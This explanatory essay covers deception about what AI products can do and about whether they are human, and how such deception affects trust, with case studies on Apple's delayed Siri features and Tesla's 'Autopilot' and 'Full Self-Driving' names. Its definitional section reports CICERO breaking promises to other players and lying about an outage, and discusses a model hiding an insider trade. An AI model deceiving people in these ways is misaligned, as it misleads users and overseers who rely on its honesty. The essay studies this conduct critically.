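# Deception about what AI systems can do and whether they are human, and its effect on trust

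## Two false beliefs about AI systems, and how they arise

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) products, such as chatbots, voice assistants and driver-assistance software, may believe that a system can do something it cannot, or that they are dealing with a human when a program is producing the messages. A false belief about ability usually begins with an ability claim, which is a statement, name, advertisement or demonstration used to tell buyers what an AI product can do. A false belief about identity results from identity deception, which means leading someone to think that an AI system is a human, or a particular kind of human such as a doctor.

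*Deceitful Media* (Natale, 2021) traces the long history of both beliefs. In the late eighteenth century, audiences marvelled at the Mechanical Turk, an apparent chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside making the moves. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether computers could convince human judges that they were people.

A single demonstration can raise both problems. In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a recording in which Duplex, a program that makes phone calls, booked an appointment at a hair salon. Its synthetic voice paused and hesitated, and the employee who answered apparently took it for a person. Some critics objected that Google had deceived the employee. Others, as Natale recounts, suspected that Google had deceived its audience, because the businesses in its recordings never gave their names, there was no background noise, and nobody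 asked for a contact number. These oddities do not show that Google faked anything. But the two complaints are hard to reconcile, since if Google had staged the call, there may have been no deceived employee.

### What counts as deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* starts from the dictionary definition of deception, "to cause to believe what is false". This broad definition suits the study of AI products because one can ask what somebody believed, and what caused the belief, before settling what anybody intended. It also covers more than false statements. People can deceive by keeping silent, by wearing a police uniform, or by booking a hotel room as "Dr." to pass for a physician. A product's name or a chatbot's profile photograph can also cause false beliefs.

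False beliefs about AI systems have three common sources. One is what the company behind a system says about it. Meta built CICERO to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. CICERO's developers described it as "largely honest and helpful", but Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game transcripts and found otherwise. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England there.

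False beliefs also come from the system's own output. CICERO once went offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault. When a human player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The remaining source of false belief is users' readiness to treat a fluent machine as a person. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple conversational program, and was dismayed when users credited it with intelligence and empathy even though they knew it was software. Judith Simon's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025) uses ELIZA to show how old this habit is. The sources of false belief often combine. Google designed Duplex's voice to hesitate, and this worked because listeners tend to hear a hesitating voice as human.

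Puffery is sales praise so vague that it creates no definite belief and a reasonable buyer would not rely on it. US law does not treat it as deception. "The most delightful assistant you will ever own" is probably puffery, but "Handles nine calls in ten without human help" is a factual claim that a test could prove false. An advertiser must have evidence for such a claim, known as substantiation, before making it.

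### How one false belief carries the other

Suppose someone describes chest pains to a chatbot that introduces itself as a doctor. The belief that a doctor is answering is about identity, but it leads to beliefs about ability as well. The person assumes that the adviser has examined patients, would recognise an emergency, and could lose a licence for bad advice. The chatbot doesn't have to state any of this, because the word "doctor" implies it. The chatbot "Emilie", for example, presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist.

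Simon makes the same point about a client who mistakes a chatbot for a human psychotherapist and so trusts it to understand and care. She argues that a program may imitate a therapist's conversation fairly well, but most approaches to therapy also depend on the therapist's attitude to the client and the relationship between them. She grants that a strict behaviourist might deny this and accept the chatbot as a full substitute. The client would still have a false belief about identity, but the behaviourist would deny that the client had lost anything by it.

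Correcting users' false belief that a chatbot is human does not always correct their false beliefs about what it can do. Public Citizen, a US campaign group, argues that even clearly labelled chatbots can lead users to believe that there is a sentient mind behind the machine. The argument includes no measure of how often this happens, but ELIZA's users are an example, since they knew they were typing to a computer program and still overestimated its abilities.

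### The dispute over intent

Many philosophers think that the dictionary definition is too broad. Under that definition, a white object in red light deceives whoever sees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a case in which Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers accept that Steffi has deceived Paul. Many others hold that deceiving is always intentional, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent.

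On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition is looser, requiring only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her on Carson's definition. A company that advertises a feature it knows is broken deceives buyers on either definition. If the company never tested the broken feature and has no view on whether it works, it deceives them only on Carson's.

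When the false statement comes from the AI system itself, it is unclear whether there is any intention to find. Park and colleagues therefore leave intention out. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user, and ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. A later survey with the same main title, by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), *AI Deception*, is more formal. A system sends a signal, the receiver forms a belief, and the receiver acts on it. The signal is deceptive if

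- the action brings the system an actual or potential gain,
- the action is rational given the receiver's belief, and
- that belief differs from the system's own.

On this account, a chatbot that invents a citation because it lacks the real one has made an error. The error becomes deception if it recurs reliably, becomes more likely as its benefit increases, and demonstrably changes what people do. Chen, Fang and colleagues want to avoid assumptions about mental states, but their last condition still compares the receiver's belief with what the system "believes", so they do not entirely succeed.

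Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, defends the opposite view, that deceit requires an intent to mislead. He imagines a system that tosses two fair coins, one to determine whether it will trade on insider information and the other to determine whether it will admit to trading. A quarter of the time the result is "I will trade, I will not admit it", which looks like deceit, but the system didn't choose concealment for its effect on anyone. The example is a good reason not to infer deceit from one conversation. It is a weaker objection to Park and colleagues, who require a systematic pattern that serves some goal, because two fair coins produce no such pattern and serve no goal.

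Shkolnikov also proposes testing whether a model tends to give false answers mainly when it benefits from them, which would be evidence that the advantage of misleading people is shaping its answers. For example, a model that has made an illicit trade benefits from denying it, but a model that has made no trade gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. He accepts that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks, but objects that it is too coarse to explain why a model produced a given output. On this account, much of the disagreement is about whether a definition should classify risks or explain individual outputs.

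A middle position holds that behaviour can reveal intent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a criterion from Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one course over another. The test is whether the agent would have been as content with the alternative if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. For example, a company might give its chatbot a photograph of a smiling woman. If the company would not have used the photograph had customers been certain to believe the chatbot was human without it, then it intended them to hold that false belief.

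Simon would drop the requirement that deception be intentional, for practical reasons. The harm can be the same with or without intent, outsiders often cannot discover what was intended, and a broader definition makes it easier to hold developers responsible. She acknowledges the objection that this blurs the line between being deceived and making a mistake. She responds with an analogy to discrimination, which requires intent under one legal doctrine but only unequal effects under another. The analogy works well for liability but is weaker as an argument about the meaning of "deception", since one could say that a negligent company "misled" its users and hold it just as responsible. Users' beliefs and losses are the same under either definition, but how much blame the company deserves may well depend on what it knew.

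### Banal deception

The dispute is hardest to settle for humanlike design, because there may be no false statement and no intent to mislead. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) counts such design as deception, intentional or not, once it extends to claimed humanlikeness, agency and selfhood. The philosopher Marchegiani, as summarised in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026), argues that if deception requires an intention to mislead, it is unclear whether humanlike chatbots always qualify. Marchegiani prefers to speak of "anthropomorphic false beliefs" and their effect on a person's autonomy.

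Natale uses the term "banal deception" for the everyday ways in which a technology draws on its users' perception and psychology without trying to pass as human. He gives it five features. First, it is ordinary. When the researcher Andrea Guzman interviewed users of Apple's assistant Siri, they wondered whether it made them lazy, but did not puzzle over the boundary between humans and machines. Second, it has some value for the user. Third, users take it for granted and do not think of it as deception. Fourth, it leaves gaps for them to fill, as when people imagine a personality behind a disembodied voice. Fifth, designers plan for it.

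Users take part in the illusion, much as cinema audiences do. People wish Amazon's Alexa goodnight while knowing that it will not sleep. *Digital media and the banalization of deception* (Natale, 2024) points to ChatGPT's word-by-word display of answers, a small design choice that invites people to treat the program as human. In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) hope that users who recognise their own part in the deception can take back some control. They concede that calling people complicit in their own manipulation may sound harsh, and note that children are less able to resist it.

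Natale himself raises the obvious objection that this makes deception part of normal perception. He replies that deception ranges from fraud to barely noticeable effects, and that one should judge each case by its consequences. This does not fully answer the objection, because someone who says goodnight to Alexa while knowing what it is has no false belief about it, and so is not deceived even in the broad dictionary sense. The term has also been extended to plain mistakes. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people about ChatGPT and counted over-simplified and outdated answers as banal deception. Chen, Fang and colleagues would see these answers as simple errors unless they formed a reliable pattern that brought some benefit. The idea of banal deception is most useful for features that prepare people to believe something false, such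 as a warm voice or a human name.

### Trust, and how deception comes to light

Trust is the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party's actions. This definition comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), and UC San Diego's *Trust* reproduces their wording. Under their definition, the person trusting expects the other party to do something important to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Some studies measure trust without this vulnerability. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), for instance, treats trust as a general positive expectation, which a person can report in a survey without risking anything.

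Overtrust is relying on a system for more than it can do, and undertrust is rejecting a system that is reliable. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) describes the aim as trust that matches a system's real capabilities. It also notes that people trust one another based on perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and that only ability transfers easily to software. This is one reason to distinguish a deceived user's trust in a product from their trust in the company that sold it. When the product fails, the user trusts its ability less, but any doubts about integrity more naturally concern the company.

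Simon expects that a user who discovers a hidden chatbot will, at best, lower their trust in it to the level it deserves. At worst, the user's distrust will spread to the institution that used the chatbot, or to communication in general.

How people find out may matter too. Disclosure means telling people, before or during an interaction, that AI is involved. Exposure means that someone other than the responsible party reveals hidden AI use or a false claim. Confession falls between them, because the responsible party reveals the truth, but only after people have relied on the falsehood.

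Besides confession, there are several main ways that deception about AI systems is discovered. The simplest is that a buyer tries a feature and it does not work. This catches false claims about ability far better than false claims about identity, because a chatbot that passes as a person can still hold a good conversation. *Conversational AI Systems for Social Good* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a Reddit account whose posts were written by the language model GPT-3 and which went unnoticed for weeks because the posts were coherent and convincing. Outside investigators can find more, as when Park and colleagues went through CICERO's transcripts and found deceptions that Meta's paper had not reported. Leaked documents, such as internal messages or test results, can show what a company knew when it made a claim, so they are especially valuable when intent is disputed.

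Technical detection means looking for traces of a machine in text, audio or an account's pattern of activity. The result is usually a probability, which people can dispute. The critics who noticed that Google's recordings lacked background noise did a rough version of this by ear.

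## Apple's advertised Siri that did not yet exist

In June 2024 Apple announced a much more capable version of Siri, the voice assistant on its phones, as part of a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. Apple advertised the new Siri heavily when it launched the iPhone 16 that September, but the phones went on sale without the new version. In May 2026 Apple was still promising Siri features in future software updates.

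### What Apple showed and what it sold

Apple gave the first demonstration on 10 June 2024, at its annual conference for software developers. It promised three new abilities:

- Siri would draw on "personal context", meaning the user's own messages, emails, calendar and files. Kelsey Peterson, a director of machine learning at Apple, asked when her mother's flight was landing, and Siri found the flight details in an email and checked them against live tracking.
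- Siri would have "onscreen awareness", so that a user could ask it to act on whatever the phone was displaying.
- Siri would take hundreds of new actions in and across apps. For instance, a user could tell it to send Saturday's barbecue photographs to a friend, and it would find the photographs and send them.

Much of this detail comes from the *Second Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), which Clarkson Law Firm filed on behalf of buyers who sued Apple. The lawyers quote Apple's presentations and press releases at length, with timestamps, so those parts are easy to check. Their claims about Apple's motives and knowledge are allegations.

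In June, Apple mostly used the future tense ("Siri will be able to"). Craig Federighi, its head of software, told the audience that Apple Intelligence would arrive that autumn as a beta, or unfinished test version, and that some features would follow over the next year.

The first iPhone 16s reached buyers around 20 September with no Apple Intelligence features. On 28 October Apple released the first group of features, which could polish a user's writing, summarise notifications and messages, and remove unwanted objects from photographs. Siri gained a glowing border, better handling of ordinary language and the ability to answer questions about Apple products. Later updates, up to March 2025, added image generators and a link to ChatGPT. None of these updates gave Siri the three abilities Apple had demonstrated.

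### How the advertisements described the present

The best-known advertisement starred the actor Bella Ramsey. Ramsey spots an acquaintance in a hallway, can't remember his name, and asks Siri whom they met at a café a couple of months ago. Siri immediately replies, "You met Zac Wingate at Café Grenel." "More personal Siri" appears on the screen, and the advertisement ends with "Hello, Apple Intelligence" and the name of the phone. In small, faint type, Apple added that Apple Intelligence was "coming fall 2024" and that "some features and languages will be coming over the next year".

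Viewers who see somebody ask a phone a question and get an answer naturally conclude that the phone can already do this. A staged demonstration like this doesn't show when the feature will be available, so to avoid the mistake, viewers would have to read the small print and work out that "some features" included the only one in the advertisement. Even a careful reader could have taken "coming fall 2024" to apply to that feature.

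Apple placed the phrase "available now" at the top of its Apple Intelligence web page, above descriptions of individual features. This misleads in a different way, because "Apple Intelligence" is the name of a whole set of features. The phrase can be true of some and false of others, and readers can't tell from the heading which ones to exclude. The descriptions were also in the present tense. For example, Apple wrote that awareness of personal context "enables Siri to help".

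It is unclear when the phrase first appeared. Clarkson Law Firm dates it to around 20 September 2024, before Apple had released any of the features. But the firm also quotes a buyer, apparently writing in late October, who acknowledged that Apple's website did not yet advertise the features as available. If the buyer was right, the phrase probably appeared when Apple released the first features on 28 October. The phrase was false about the new Siri on either date.

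### The delay and the advertising inquiry

Buyers found that the advertised Siri was missing when they set up their phones. One wrote on Apple's support forum in October 2024 that a new iPhone 16 was "virtually the same" as the iPhone 12 it replaced. On 2 March 2025, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman posted the five-month-old Ramsey ad and pointed out that the phone still could not do what the ad showed.

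Five days later an Apple spokeswoman, Jacqueline Roy, told the blogger John Gruber that the more personal Siri was "going to take us longer than we thought" and that Apple now expected to release it "in the coming year". Apple admitted only that the release was delayed. It also withdrew the Ramsey advertisement within days. The buyers' lawyers say this happened on 10 March, but a news report they cite about the withdrawal is dated 8 March.

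The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the US advertising industry's self-regulation system, had meanwhile opened its own inquiry. It cannot fine companies, and they follow its recommendations voluntarily. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) reports the NAD's finding that "Available Now" reasonably conveyed that every listed feature, including the image generators and the ChatGPT link, was ready when the iPhone 16 launched. The NAD also found that Apple lacked proper support for that claim when it first made it, and that its footnotes were neither clear enough nor close enough to the heading. Apple disagreed about the features that had since arrived, but agreed to follow the recommendations. It then removed the phrase, according to MacRumors' *Apple Complies With Recommendation to Remove 'Available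 Now' From Apple Intelligence Page* (2025).

During the inquiry, Apple told the NAD about the delay, changed the Siri claims and permanently dropped the Ramsey video, so the NAD closed that part of the inquiry without ruling on the new Siri. The buyers' lawyers overstate the outcome when they write that the NAD found "available now" to convey that the updated Siri was ready at launch. The NAD's reasoning about the other features would probably apply to Siri too, because Siri was described under the same heading.

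### A late feature or a false one

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in a federal court in California on 19 March 2025, and the court later combined seven similar cases with his. The plaintiffs in *Landsheft v. Apple* argued that they would not have bought their phones, or would have paid less, if they had known the new Siri was missing.

Apple replied that it had told customers from the start that features would arrive over time, and that it had delivered more than 20 of them. In its motion to dismiss, it said the dispute was about a delay to just two Siri features, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to U.S. Class Action Lawsuit Over Delayed Siri Features* (2025). It also argued that people buy iPhones for many reasons besides Siri.

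A late feature is different from a false one, because a company can forecast a release date honestly and with good reason and still miss it. Some people who followed Apple closely expected to wait for the Siri features. In July 2024 the software developer Michael Tsai, whose *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (2026) collects reactions to the case, published a post titled "Apple Intelligence for Siri in Spring 2025". Someone who read it and bought an iPhone 16 in September would have been wrong only about how long the wait would be.

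This defence works for forecasts but not for claims about the present. Apple knew what software it was putting on its phones in September 2024. If viewers took the Ramsey advertisement to show something the phone could already do, Apple must have known they were wrong. The defence therefore depends on whether reasonable viewers did take it that way, despite the small print, and no court has decided that.

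Whether the forecasts were honest depends on what Apple knew. Clarkson Law Firm alleges that Apple had no working version of the new Siri when it began advertising it, and knew it could not deliver one in 2024 or even 2025. Most of the support for this comes from Bloomberg's reporting in March 2025. Its reporter Mark Gurman wrote that executives had voiced strong concerns internally because the features did not work properly, or as advertised, in Apple's own tests. Some employees in the AI division thought Apple might have to scrap them. Robby Walker, a senior director for Siri, called the delays "ugly" at a staff meeting and said of the unfinished features, "We showed people before."

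Walker's remark is good evidence that Apple demonstrated the features before finishing them, but not that Apple already expected to miss its dates. The reported concerns are stronger evidence of that, though the lawyers do not establish that executives held them as early as September 2024. The concerns are more damaging for the following months, when Apple kept running the advertisement.

Apple's internal records could settle the matter. The company gave the plaintiffs 14,471 documents and answered written questions about the development and timing of the features. Clarkson Law Firm's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026) gives the amount of material, but not what the lawyers learned from it about Apple's expectations. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), both sides agreed that the evidence confirmed "the existence, development,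 and marketing" of the features. This is hard to reconcile with the allegation that the new Siri did not exist. Both claims could be nearly right if Apple had only an early prototype, which the lawyers elsewhere call "barely functional".

Apple also argued that buyers would have no damages left to claim once it delivered the features. It relied on *Waller v. Hewlett-Packard* (2013), in which a judge refused to let buyers sue as a group because a software update had given them what they paid for. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) points out that, because of the settlement, no court tested this argument against the Siri claims. Late delivery would not make the original advertisements accurate. It probably would not remove the whole loss either, because a buyer who waits two years for a feature has missed two years of using it on a phone that is ageing. Most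 buyers also could not easily undo the purchase because, as Tsai notes, they probably no longer have their old phone by the time they might want to return the new iPhone.

### The settlement

To estimate what buyers had lost, the plaintiffs' lawyers commissioned a choice-based conjoint survey, in which people choose repeatedly between versions of a product with different features and prices. A statistician then uses their choices to work out how much each feature is worth to them. Based on the survey, an iPhone with "AI Enhanced Siri" would sell for 5.5% more than the same phone with "Basic Siri". At an average price of about $1,110, that is roughly $61 per phone, or $2.26 billion for about 37 million phones. The survey compared having the feature with never getting it, so it may overstate the loss from a delay.

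Apple and the plaintiffs signed a settlement on 5 May 2026. Apple agreed to pay $250 million, about 11% of the estimated loss, and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement covers about 36 million US buyers of an iPhone 15 Pro, iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Claimants must confirm, though not under penalty of perjury, that they expected a Siri Apple Intelligence feature and did not receive it.

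The standard payment is $25 per device, but Apple's total payment is fixed, so the actual amount depends on the number of claims. The lawyers plan to request up to $70 million in fees and $600,000 in expenses. Administration may cost about $5.4 million, and the named plaintiffs may share $130,000. Subtracting all of this would leave about $173.8 million, before any interest. The payment per device is that sum divided by the number of devices claimed, up to $95.

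| Share of devices claimed | Number of devices | Payment per device |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 1.3 million | $95 (about $130 without the limit) |
| 4.9% | 1.8 million | $95 |
| 10% | 3.7 million | about $47 |
| 18.8% | 7.0 million | $25 |
| 100% | 37.1 million | about $4.70 |

In three earlier settlements with Apple that Clarkson Law Firm lists, between 2.57% and 3.6% of those eligible made claims. Similar rates here would raise payments to the limit, but the judge understood from both sides that this was unlikely because they planned an extensive campaign to notify buyers. GadgetBond's *Apple Siri AI settlement could pay $61 per iPhone* (2026) estimates at least $61 per device, which, on the figures above, would mean claims for no more than about 2.85 million devices. If money is left over after payments reach the limit, none of it goes back to Apple.

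Judge Noël Wise gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026, which Miller (2026), in *Apple Siri settlement*, reported as approval. The court has not given final approval. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) contains no finding on whether Apple broke the law. Five of the named plaintiffs objected that the settlement should distinguish between buyers because some had much stronger claims than others. Wise disagreed, reasoning that the new Siri features had the same underlying value on every eligible phone.

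Buyers can submit claims until 21 December 2026, according to Levine (2026), in *Apple Intelligence Settlement*. Wise first set the final hearing for 29 September 2027, but the court later moved it to 24 February 2027, according to PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected*.

Shareholders sued separately. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025), filed for a police pension fund, names Apple, its chief executive Tim Cook and two other executives as defendants. Investors accuse Apple of downplaying how long it would take to build the AI features into Siri, according to the Daily Journal. Other shareholders sued on Apple's behalf in a derivative suit. The consumer settlement explicitly leaves both cases open, so buyers who accept it give up no claims in either.

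### Effects on trust

The 5.5% figure measures how much people would pay for the new Siri, not whether disappointed buyers trusted Apple less or stopped using the assistant. The evidence on trust in the court papers is anecdotal. One buyer wrote, "I'm highly disappointed and feel like I was scammed", which is a complaint about Apple's honesty more than about Siri's ability. But the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which comments to quote, and people who post on a support forum are not typical buyers.

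Clarkson Law Firm also asserts that iPhone 16 sales fell "in reaction to the truth". To support this, it quotes a Morgan Stanley analyst on why people upgrade their phones, which is not evidence about sales after the announcement. The firm also cites an article reporting that Morgan Stanley lowered its estimates for Apple in March 2025, but according to the headline, tariffs were a reason as well as the Siri delay.

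## Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla, the electric car maker run by Elon Musk, began calling its driver-assistance software "Autopilot" in 2014 and began selling a more expensive package as "Full Self-Driving" in 2016. Neither product let a car drive safely without a human watching the road. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that both names were misleading.

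### What the software did

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, where the car needs no driver. Tesla sold Level 2 systems, which can steer and control the car's speed but require the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

Basic Autopilot kept the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Enhanced Autopilot could also park the car, bring it to its owner and follow a route on the highway. Full Self-Driving also steered on city streets and responded to traffic lights and stop signs. The driver remained responsible with all three, though a car that does so much can easily seem to need no help.

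Buyers see a product's name on the website, on the order form and in the car, usually without the warnings in the manual, and owners repeat it to other people. "Full Self-Driving" is a plain description of an ability. "Autopilot" is a metaphor, which Tesla has long defended by pointing out that aircraft autopilots still need a pilot. The comparison is fair, but it only helps buyers who know what pilots do while the autopilot is on. In everyday English, doing something "on autopilot" means doing it without paying attention.

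### The California ruling

The California DMV began investigating in 2021 and filed formal accusations in November 2023. It objected to the two names and to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features could not drive themselves when Tesla published the advertisements, and still could not in December 2025. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes involving state agencies, held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and proposed a decision in November. The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December.

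*FSD false advertising case*, from Electrek, a news site openly critical of Tesla, quotes the judge's main passages on the two names. The judge did not find "Autopilot" unambiguously false, but wrote that Tesla's use of it followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity. A company using this tactic picks a word with an ambitious meaning, which customers hear, and a modest one, which the company points to if anybody complains. But the judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". In a passage quoted by the Daily Dot, the judge wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with this feature could travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention".

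At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers defended the company by pointing to its many warnings that drivers must supervise the features, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). They also argued that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, but the judge rejected this reading because Tesla had written in the present tense. Tesla also claimed that no reasonable person could take "Full Self-Driving" literally. That claim is hard to reconcile with Tesla charging thousands of dollars for the package and telling buyers that their cars already had the hardware for it.

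The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reported that Tesla also claimed a constitutional right to free speech and argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 without acting. US law gives little protection to misleading advertising, so the free speech defence works only if the names were not misleading. The argument about delay has more to do with whether it was fair to punish Tesla than with whether the names misled buyers. A regulator's silence does not correct a buyer's false belief, and some buyers may have taken it for approval.

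The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Buyers received no money, because the judge found that the case had not established a measurable financial loss.

### Tesla's changes and its lawsuit

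Tesla had already renamed its main package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations. In January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing*. It also stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a one-time $8,000 and now offers it only as a $99 monthly subscription. Subscribers pay for what the software does that month, so Tesla no longer has to sell new customers on what it might do years later.

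On 17 February 2026 the California DMV accepted these changes and dropped the threat of suspension, as it announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla kept the phrase "Full Self-Driving", which the judge had condemned more strongly than "Autopilot", and now relies on a one-word qualifier to correct the impression it gives.

Four days earlier, Tesla had sued in a Los Angeles court to vacate the "deeply flawed" order, Konnath (2026) reports in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were actually confused about whether Tesla's cars needed a driver. The court does not seem to have ruled yet. In October 2026, Tesla also dropped "self-driving" from its branding in Europe to satisfy regulators there, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions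 Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

### Why investors lost and drivers got further

Investors sued Tesla and Musk in federal court over statements made between 2019 and 2023. These included an assurance that drivers would be able to "go to sleep" in their cars by 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk's Autopilot Marketing* (2024). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the suit on 30 September 2024. She found that most of the statements were legally protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false when Tesla made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024).

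The judge held that some statements were puffery, too general for anyone to verify objectively. Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* quotes several, including that Tesla's cars were "absurdly safe" and that Autopilot was "superhuman". She was surely right about "absurdly safe", but the investors had a point when they argued that "superhuman" meant safer than a human driver, since one can compare crash rates with and without the software. She also counted some of Tesla's hopes about timing as puffery, such as having the technology ready "aspirationally by the end of the year".

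The investors appealed and lost again in December 2025, this time on grounds other than puffery. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that they had not adequately alleged that the statements were false, or that Musk had been at least deliberately reckless in making them. For example, Musk had called the software "capable of zero intervention drives", but had also acknowledged that he still had to intervene. The judges gave weight to Tesla's statement that the technology required "a fully attentive driver". Two weeks later, similar warnings did not protect Tesla in California. The Ninth Circuit panel refused to rehear the investors' case in January 2026, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

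Drivers brought a separate case, led by Thomas LoSavio, who paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and $3,000 for Full Self-Driving in early 2017. Their case relied mainly on Tesla's statement that all its new cars had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability". In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin certified the case as a class action, which allowed thousands of California buyers to sue together. Her reasoning is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025).

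Tesla pointed to customers who had regarded the hardware statement as "mere puffery". Lin answered that the test was what a reasonable consumer would consider important, so the views of a handful of buyers did not settle it. The statement is also much easier to check than "absurdly safe", because it concerns whether a car has adequate cameras, sensors and computing power. Musk later told investors that Tesla would have to replace the computers of Full Self-Driving buyers who had its third-generation hardware.

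Tesla's warnings also did not defeat the claim at this stage. Its manuals described what the cars could do at the time, while the hardware statement was about what they would be able to do later. Tesla's website warned that self-driving depended on "regulatory approval", but a buyer could accept this and still believe that the hardware was ready. The warning may have made matters worse by leading buyers to blame regulators for the delay. LoSavio's lawyers produced evidence that Tesla had never applied for approval to deploy a more automated car in California.

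The investors needed specific facts that strongly suggested fraud or extreme recklessness for their case to proceed, while the drivers, under California's consumer laws, needed a misrepresentation that would matter to a reasonable buyer. Lin was deciding only whether buyers could sue together, so she did not rule that the hardware statement was false.

Even so, she left out much of what the drivers wanted. She excluded people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot, because Tesla did not market that package as full self-driving. She also excluded Musk's promise that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country, because too few buyers were likely to have seen it; one of his posts about it drew only about 300 reactions.

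The class action eventually failed over whether every buyer had seen Tesla's statement about the hardware. In December 2019 more than 11 million people visited Tesla's website, but only about 14,000 opened the Autopilot page, where the statement appeared. Lin thought that nearly everyone spending thousands of dollars on the software would have read Tesla's description of it, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed and reversed her order on 16 October 2026. *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that customers could buy the package without opening that page, so the drivers could not show that every buyer had seen the statement.

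The appeals court did not decide whether the statement was true, and LoSavio's own case continues. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Another buyer, Waller, had already filed a proposed nationwide class action covering cars with Tesla's older hardware (*Class Action Complaint*, 2026).

Ehsan suggests that claims about material every buyer saw would be easier to bring as class actions. The name "Full Self-Driving" is an obvious example, since nobody could buy the package without seeing it. But Lin had earlier limited the drivers' case to the hardware and cross-country statements, so the appeals court did not consider whether the name alone could support a class action.

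### What the names lead drivers to believe

A survey by a polling expert Tesla hired for the DMV case found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused about the systems' abilities because of their names, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Electrek doesn't give the sample size or the questions, and "partly confused" could mean anything from mild doubt to believing it is fine to sleep at the wheel. Still, this finding from Tesla's own expert is hard to reconcile with the company's complaint that nobody proved any confusion.

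In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers. It gave them the names of five Level 2 systems, without saying who made them, and asked what they thought would be safe to do while using each one. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most about a third for each of the other four names. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. Because drivers saw only the names, the survey comes close to isolating their effect. However, Autopilot was already famous, so some drivers may have been responding to news stories about Tesla.

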